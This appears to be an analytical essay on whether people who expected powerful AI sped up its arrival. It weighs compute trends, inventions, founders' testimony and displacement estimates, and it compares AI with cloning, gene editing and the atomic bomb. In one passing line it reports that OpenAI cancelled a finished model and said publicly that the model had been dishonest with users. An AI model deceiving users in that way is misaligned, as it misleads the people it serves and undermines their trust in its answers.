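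### Technologies that people have held back

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has shown that they have produced one. The bans have held partly because few people wanted a clone, infertile couples had other treatments, and most attempts to clone animals failed. Nobody who feared human cloning had a reason to open a more careful clinic to get there first, because the first clone would not have given its maker power over anyone else.

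Editing the genes of human embryos was easier, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that one person can break a widely held norm before anyone notices, but it did not start a race, because there turned out to be no reward even for the first person to do it.

The 1970s pause in genetic engineering is closer to what Amodei proposes. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists complied, agreed on safety rules at a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following February, and then went back to work. The pause did not prevent a large industry from growing afterwards. But few laboratories did such experiments, most of them relied on public money that governments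 could withdraw, and hardly any companies were waiting to sell the results. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so each month of delay costs their investors far more than it cost the biologists.

### Are the warnings advertising?

When a company says its product is powerful enough to end the world, it is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* charges that costly safety rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups unable to afford them. It adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at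 Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister.

The usual reply is that the warnings came before the companies. Altman published his warning about superhuman AI in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. Legg gave his bleak forecast in 2009, before DeepMind was founded, and Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic. This is strong evidence that they did not invent the fear to sell a product, but much weaker evidence about why they repeat it now, because a sincere belief can also be good for business.

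The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover few start-ups, because they would apply only to developers that train very large models and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A joint slowdown could still help Anthropic by preserving its lead over other large companies, and Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

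The steps a company takes alone are therefore better evidence of its motives than the steps it asks everyone to take. OpenAI cancelled a finished model and said publicly that it had been dishonest with users, which makes advertising an unlikely motive. Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret, because a company about to sell shares also has commercial reasons to protect its models from theft.

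## How to tell the effect of belief from independent trends

People who expected powerful AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI has advanced quickly since. But over the same years, chips also got cheaper, researchers found better methods and companies found customers. The table lists five tests for judging how much belief contributed. Each would come out differently if belief had mattered little.

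| Test | Likely result if belief had a large effect | Likely result if AI would have advanced much the same anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in trend | Growth speeds up soon after believers act | Growth is steady, or changes when a new chip or method arrives |
| Origin of inventions | Most come from laboratories founded to build AGI | Most come from universities and ordinary companies |
| Similar work elsewhere | Nobody else was close | Unconnected groups were months behind |
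| Founders' testimony | Founders say they would not have started without the belief | Founders say they would have done similar work anyway |
| Changes of belief | People speed up or stop although the technology is the same | People carry on as before |

### Breaks in the trend

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is one of the easiest inputs to track. Epoch AI estimates that for notable models it has grown by a factor of four to five a year since about 2010, compared with about 1.5 a year in the decades before. Better chips explain this acceleration better than the founding of DeepMind, which happened at about the same time. DeepMind was a small company that started with $2 million, while university researchers were discovering that graphics chips, which manufacturers had improved for video games, could train neural networks much faster than ordinary processors.

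A few years later, believers at DeepMind, spending Google's money, did push the largest training runs well ahead of the trend, though the trend then caught up. In 2022, researchers who went on to found Epoch AI found a further change in late 2015, when some companies began training models with 10 to 100 times as much computing as the existing trend implied. DeepMind's AlphaGo was one of the first. Danny Hernandez, an early OpenAI researcher, helped to show that the largest runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Over five years, that rate gives a 100,000-fold increase, compared with about 1,800-fold at 4.5 times a year. The period ended with AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, and GPT-3 used only about as much computing three years later.

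OpenAI opened just after the change in 2015, too late to have caused it. The computing used in the largest runs showed no clear break after Anthropic was founded or after "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" were published. This is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because the test misses small changes. Computing that grows 4.5-fold a year rises by 25 per cent about every eight weeks, so a new laboratory that raised the computing in the largest runs by 25 per cent would move the curve forward by less than two months.

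Steady growth in computing could also have depended on people who believed in AGI. If a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year, someone must still spend 3.3 times as much on the largest training runs every year for their computing to grow 4.5-fold. We can't tell from the growth curve whether the people spending that money hope for AGI or for cloud customers.

Measures of what models can do show a clearer break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by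 step before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top index score for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

The acceleration therefore followed a new method. Aschenbrenner's essay came out two months after the estimated break, and developers had begun work on the models involved well before that. But the laboratory that introduced the method was founded by people who expected powerful AI, so whether their belief sped up progress depends on whether someone else would soon have found the method.

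The atomic bomb gives a clear result on this test. The US government spent very little on uranium research until officials became convinced that a bomb could be built during the war, and then it spent thousands of times as much. Atomic bombs had no customers, so growing demand cannot explain the increase. The effect of belief is harder to isolate in AI, because businesses were raising their budgets at the same time as people who expected powerful AI.

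### Where the main inventions came from

Today's chatbots depend on several inventions from the past fifteen years. The table classifies the organisations that developed them, not the beliefs of each researcher.

| Invention | Year | Developed at | Founded to build AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the image-recognition network | 2012 | University of Toronto | No |
| The transformer | 2017 | Google, outside DeepMind | No |
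| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Yes |
| The GPT series | From 2018 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | OpenAI | Yes |

Universities and Google supplied the basic designs, and laboratories run by people who expected powerful AI worked out how to make them bigger and more useful. The transformer was probably the most important single change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, says that replacing the previous design with the transformer made a huge difference, and that the advantage grows as models get larger. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, and Google already sold advertisements alongside its translation service.

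Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, more computing and a larger network. In the 2020 version, each tenfold increase in computing cut the model's error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. Researchers could measure this on small models and then estimate how well a much more expensive one would perform. henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that nobody would have wanted to put hundreds of millions of dollars into a training run without such predictions. The formula came from a laboratory of believers in powerful AI, and it contained a mistake about how to divide computing between a larger network and more data. DeepMind, another believers' laboratory, corrected the mistake in 2022.

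The blog post also quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI planned GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. They all had the same chips and transformer, so the disagreement was about what a much larger model would do. This is the best example of a belief changing the pace of AI. The belief that mattered most was that scaling would work, although Amodei saw scaling as the fastest route to AGI.

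Learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer, began partly as safety research. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, thinks the method removed an obstacle to selling language models. In messages published in 2023 as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he guessed that it had caused a huge increase in investment and perhaps a race between Microsoft and Google. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, had argued that it mattered much less commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Nobody has shown how popular ChatGPT would have been if it had been trained by imitation alone.

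### Who else was close

Knowing who invented something first isn't enough to work out how long everyone else would have taken. In 2011, before AlexNet, a Swiss group won smaller image-recognition contests with similar networks. Academics had trained simple systems from human feedback since the 2000s. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu published evidence in 2017 that neural networks improve predictably with more data, more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Google released its language model BERT four months after OpenAI's first GPT, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

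GPT-3 had no such close competitor. According to figures in OpenAI's paper on the model, it used almost ten times as much training compute as T5, which Google had published in October 2019. At 4.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold gap takes about 18 months to close, so Google might have reached the same scale in the spring of 2021. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, so on that estimate OpenAI brought models of this size forward by about a year. But Google might have moved more slowly without a rival, or decided that such a large model wasn't worth the money.

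In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett et al. take this short gap as evidence that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. Assuming the same methods, the gap means that GPT-4 could have appeared at most about two years sooner, but it doesn't show how much later GPT-4 would have appeared without OpenAI. The gap could equally be short because people who expected powerful AI were quick to use the chips.

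Competitors are also less independent than their release dates suggest. DeepSeek could see that reasoning models worked before it released its own, and its head also wants to build AGI. If two laboratories reach the same result because both expect AGI, either one could disappear without delaying the result much, but the result might come much later if neither expected AGI.

Different groups tend to reach the same idea closer together in time than they build the same expensive machine. Several physicists thought of a fission chain reaction at almost the same time, but the Soviet bomb came years after the American one. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards and a determined student, so someone else would probably have built something similar within a year or two. A training run that costs many millions of dollars also needs a funder, and few people may be willing to pay for one.

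### What founders say about themselves

Founders know their own motives better than anyone, but they have reasons to misreport them. A founder may exaggerate his foresight, play down the harm he has done, or credit an opponent as a joke, as Altman may have done with Yudkowsky. Testimony is more convincing if the person gave it in private, at the time, and against their own interest. The OpenAI founders' statements during their 2017 quarrel over an "AGI dictatorship" meet these conditions better than anything they have said since.

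Even an honest founder can't report what would have happened otherwise. Altman can say that Yudkowsky influenced him, but he can't know whether somebody else would have started a similar laboratory in 2016. Legg's opinion that DeepMind had only a small effect is useful mainly because he gave a reason for it.

Habryka's judgement is also a kind of testimony, and he gave it against his own interest. He had spent almost a decade building up the community of people concerned about AI when he wrote that he worried much of this work had been bad for the world. But he wrote some of it shortly after his trust in the community was shaken by the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded the community. He also warned that he felt alienated as the community became more professional, and that people who feel this way often find elaborate reasons for preferring the past.

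Habryka noted that people worried about AI had done a very substantial share of the work towards AGI, which suggested to him that thinking about AGI all day makes researchers better at building it. But the community might also attract people who are unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas, and who would have done well in AI without the community. Habryka thought this less likely. Another participant in the discussion said that seven researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Hassabis, would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing equally able researchers who did and didn't come across the warnings early in their careers, which nobody has done.

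### When belief changes but the technology does not

American officials learned in 1944 that they were not in a race with Germany for the atomic bomb, and in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. American work on both weapons continued. Fear may still have started that work, since by then the United States had built the factories and had other reasons to finish. Checking whether work continues after a belief is disproved is therefore a better test of what sustains a race than of what started it.

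ChatGPT's release is the clearest example in AI of new beliefs changing a company's behavior while its technology barely changed. Google's managers had been holding back their own chatbot, and they stopped soon after the release. They had learned that the public wanted chatbots and that a competitor was supplying one. Beliefs about customers and rivals therefore had a large, fast effect on Google, and belief in AGI isn't needed to explain it.

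The effect of a change of mind about danger has been harder to see in the pace of work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier. METR made its assessment between mid-August and late October 2026, and Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down in the middle of that period. But METR was comparing a whole year of progress with earlier years, and most of that year came before the essay. Following Anthropic's pace for the next year would be a fairer test, though it would still lack a good comparison because OpenAI changed its behaviour too.

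Habryka and Pace acted on their change of mind by closing a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, which had cost about $110,000 a month to run. Their decision shows that a believer can stop, but the organisations that used the office could rent rooms elsewhere. The effect of stopping depends on how much of the work moves.

### How much displacement matters

Suppose AGI needs 10 units of progress and the world makes one unit a year, so AGI arrives in 10 years. If new laboratories raise the rate by 25 per cent, to 1.25 units a year, it arrives in 10/1.25 = 8 years.

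That assumes that all the newcomers' work is additional. If 60 per cent of it would have happened elsewhere anyway (displacement), the newcomers increase the rate by only 0.4 × 25 = 10 per cent. AGI then arrives in 10/1.1, or about 9.1 years, so they save 0.9 years instead of 2.

| Displacement | Real increase in the rate | Years until AGI | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
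| 30% | 17.5% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 10% | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The other input is the newcomers' share of the work, which someone could estimate roughly by counting models, papers and chips. If the true increase before displacement is anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent, and displacement is 60 per cent, the time saved is between 0.7 and 1.1 years. Displacement could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent, and with the original 25 per cent increase, the time saved then ranges from 1.7 down to 0.2 years. The result therefore depends most on displacement, which nobody can observe, because that would require knowing where OpenAI's researchers would have worked in 2019 if OpenAI had not existed, and what Google would have let them build.

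Displacement can be negative. If a new laboratory frightens its rivals into doing extra work equal to half its own, the rate rises by 37.5 per cent and AGI arrives in 7.3 years. Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that this is realistic.

The likelihood that someone else would have supplied the same money also changes over time. Few other people would have given DeepMind $2 million for AGI in 2010, so that money would probably have been hard to replace. By 2026 many investors were willing to buy Anthropic's shares, so if any one fund had not invested, others would have supplied nearly all of its money. The contributions least likely to have happened anyway were thus among the smallest in dollars, so adding up what believers spent is a misleading way to measure their influence.

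If a frontier laboratory closed, what happened next would be good evidence about displacement. If its staff and customers moved to competitors and AI advanced as fast as before, displacement would be high. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post, proposes that one close and announce that its product is too dangerous to build. The post questions the usual reply that someone else would build it, since such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might push governments to act. If governments did act, AI would slow by more than the laboratory's own contribution, and the closure would be weaker evidence about displacement.

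### Talent and hardware

If AI's progress comes mostly from faster chips, the founders could have affected it only by buying chips sooner. The decision of a few hundred talented people to work on AGI could matter much more if progress comes mostly from better methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, published figures on 4 December 2026 that suggest better methods are an important source of AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limiting the industry's speed by capping "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular skills. Kaplan replied that models can improve greatly without any change in this loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores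 on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 also had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Chan and Huamani report that METR also confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration. METR had access to the company's data and, unlike Kaplan, no stake in the argument.

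Better methods also play a large role in other estimates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16-fold to 60-fold for recent models. The highest figures are based on the models that needed the least compute to match a level another model had already reached. Developers who follow a leader can copy its methods and train on its model's answers, so these figures would be a poor guide to how fast methods would improve without the leader.

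The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of current progress to better algorithms. It also explains why adding researchers has a smaller effect than that share suggests. They need computers for experiments, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the rate of discovery. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

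Suppose that the newcomers bring 25 per cent more research talent but no extra computing, that talent supplies half of what better algorithms require, and that displacement is again 60 per cent. If algorithms account for 70 per cent of progress, the rate of progress rises by 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.5 per cent, and AGI arrives about four months sooner. If algorithms account for 30 per cent, it arrives less than two months sooner. Kaplan's account more than doubles the weight of talent in this example, but the effect remains modest unless the newcomers are much better than the people they displace.

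His figures also describe recent models, but the founders' biggest decisions came before 2021. The study behind the threefold estimate found that growth in computing contributed even more than better algorithms to progress in language models up to 2023. In those years, persuading someone to pay for a huge training run, as Amodei did with GPT-3, may have mattered as much as finding a better method, as the inventors of the transformer did.

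### Months or a decade?

Published judgements of the believers' overall effect are guesses, mostly by people who know the community well. In a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger reported the view of the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, had sped up AI through their concern about its risks. Nielsen thought that creating DeepMind and OpenAI and speeding up AI had been one of the biggest effects of that concern. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or estimate how many years sooner AI would arrive as a result.

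Habryka wrote that the community had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", though he was quite uncertain whether the world would be better without the three laboratories. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. Cowen agrees with Habryka despite welcoming AI progress more than he does, but Cowen was responding to Habryka's account and added no evidence of his own about the laboratories.

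Readers asked Habryka what "quite large" meant. One had the impression that he suspected a speedup of more than a decade. Habryka said a decade seemed extreme and put the chance of a speedup that large at about 3 per cent. Another commenter estimated five years. Someone who was pressed for a higher figure replied that, within a decade, computing would have become cheap enough for somebody to try what the laboratories were doing.

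The reader who had asked about a decade argued that a belief can change when a race starts much more than when it ends. Believers might have started serious work on AGI ten years early, but a world that started later would have much better chips and could repeat the early steps quickly. He expected that world to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long a sceptical company would have waited before doing the same large training run. Suppose it would pay only a tenth of what believers in AGI paid. If a dollar buys 35 per cent more computing each year and nothing else changes, the company waits 7.7 years. If better methods also cut the computing needed to a third each year, it waits 20 months. But believers found some of those methods. If methods had improved by only 1.7 times a year without them, the wait would be about 2.8 years. Reasonable people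 who agree about the price of chips can therefore give estimates as different as eighteen months and eight years.

David Manheim imagines a world in which nobody worries early about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies sell the first large language models as "Language Parroting Systems", a dull product for answering customers and writing business emails. Models that use as much computing as GPT-3.5 arrive in 2025, about three years late. Companies then scale them up very quickly on cheaper chips, with hardly any safety research. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with the timeline of "AI 2027", and people notice the danger only then, when it may be too late.

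Manheim says none of this is evidence, but the story reveals an assumption in the other estimates. They count the years by which believers sped up AI, but a delay is useful only if people spend it preparing. A commenter guessed that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025, because films, philosophy classes and Kurzweil's forecasts had already spread the idea of thinking machines. A reply objected that Microsoft and Facebook might not have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. Both views are plausible, and they differ mainly over how obvious the approach was before anyone had tried it.

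### Is the course of technology fixed?

Barnett and colleagues think that hard physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote Merton, who used the example of a bank to introduce the self-fulfilling prophecy, as saying that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) describes an older list of such cases, including the electrification of railways, which at least six men claimed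 to have done first.

These examples make it unlikely that any one inventor was indispensable. They are less informative about belief, because Bell and Gray both thought a telephone was possible and worth having. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out ideas that nobody pursued for decades, because no two people invented them at the same time.

criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, has collected cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were open than people naively assume. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the Mechanize argument leaves out human agency, including the chance that humanity will become better at coordinating. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also rejects total determinism and thinks that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. For Fisher and Severini, such disputes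 about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the machines.

Barnett and colleagues answer some counterexamples by arguing that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, while nuclear weapons had no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. If AI can do nearly any job, it looks more like the weapons. That is a good argument against expecting a permanent ban, but they allow for delay and write about a choice over whether to "hasten" the change. Their essay ends with an advertisement for engineers who want to accelerate the inevitable. Mechanize's founders therefore don't think the date is fixed, and they have an interest in recruiting people to their company.

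The essay's evidence from isolated civilisations is also too coarse to show whether expecting powerful AI brings it forward by years. People in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented writing independently, as the essay says, but they did so more than two thousand years apart.
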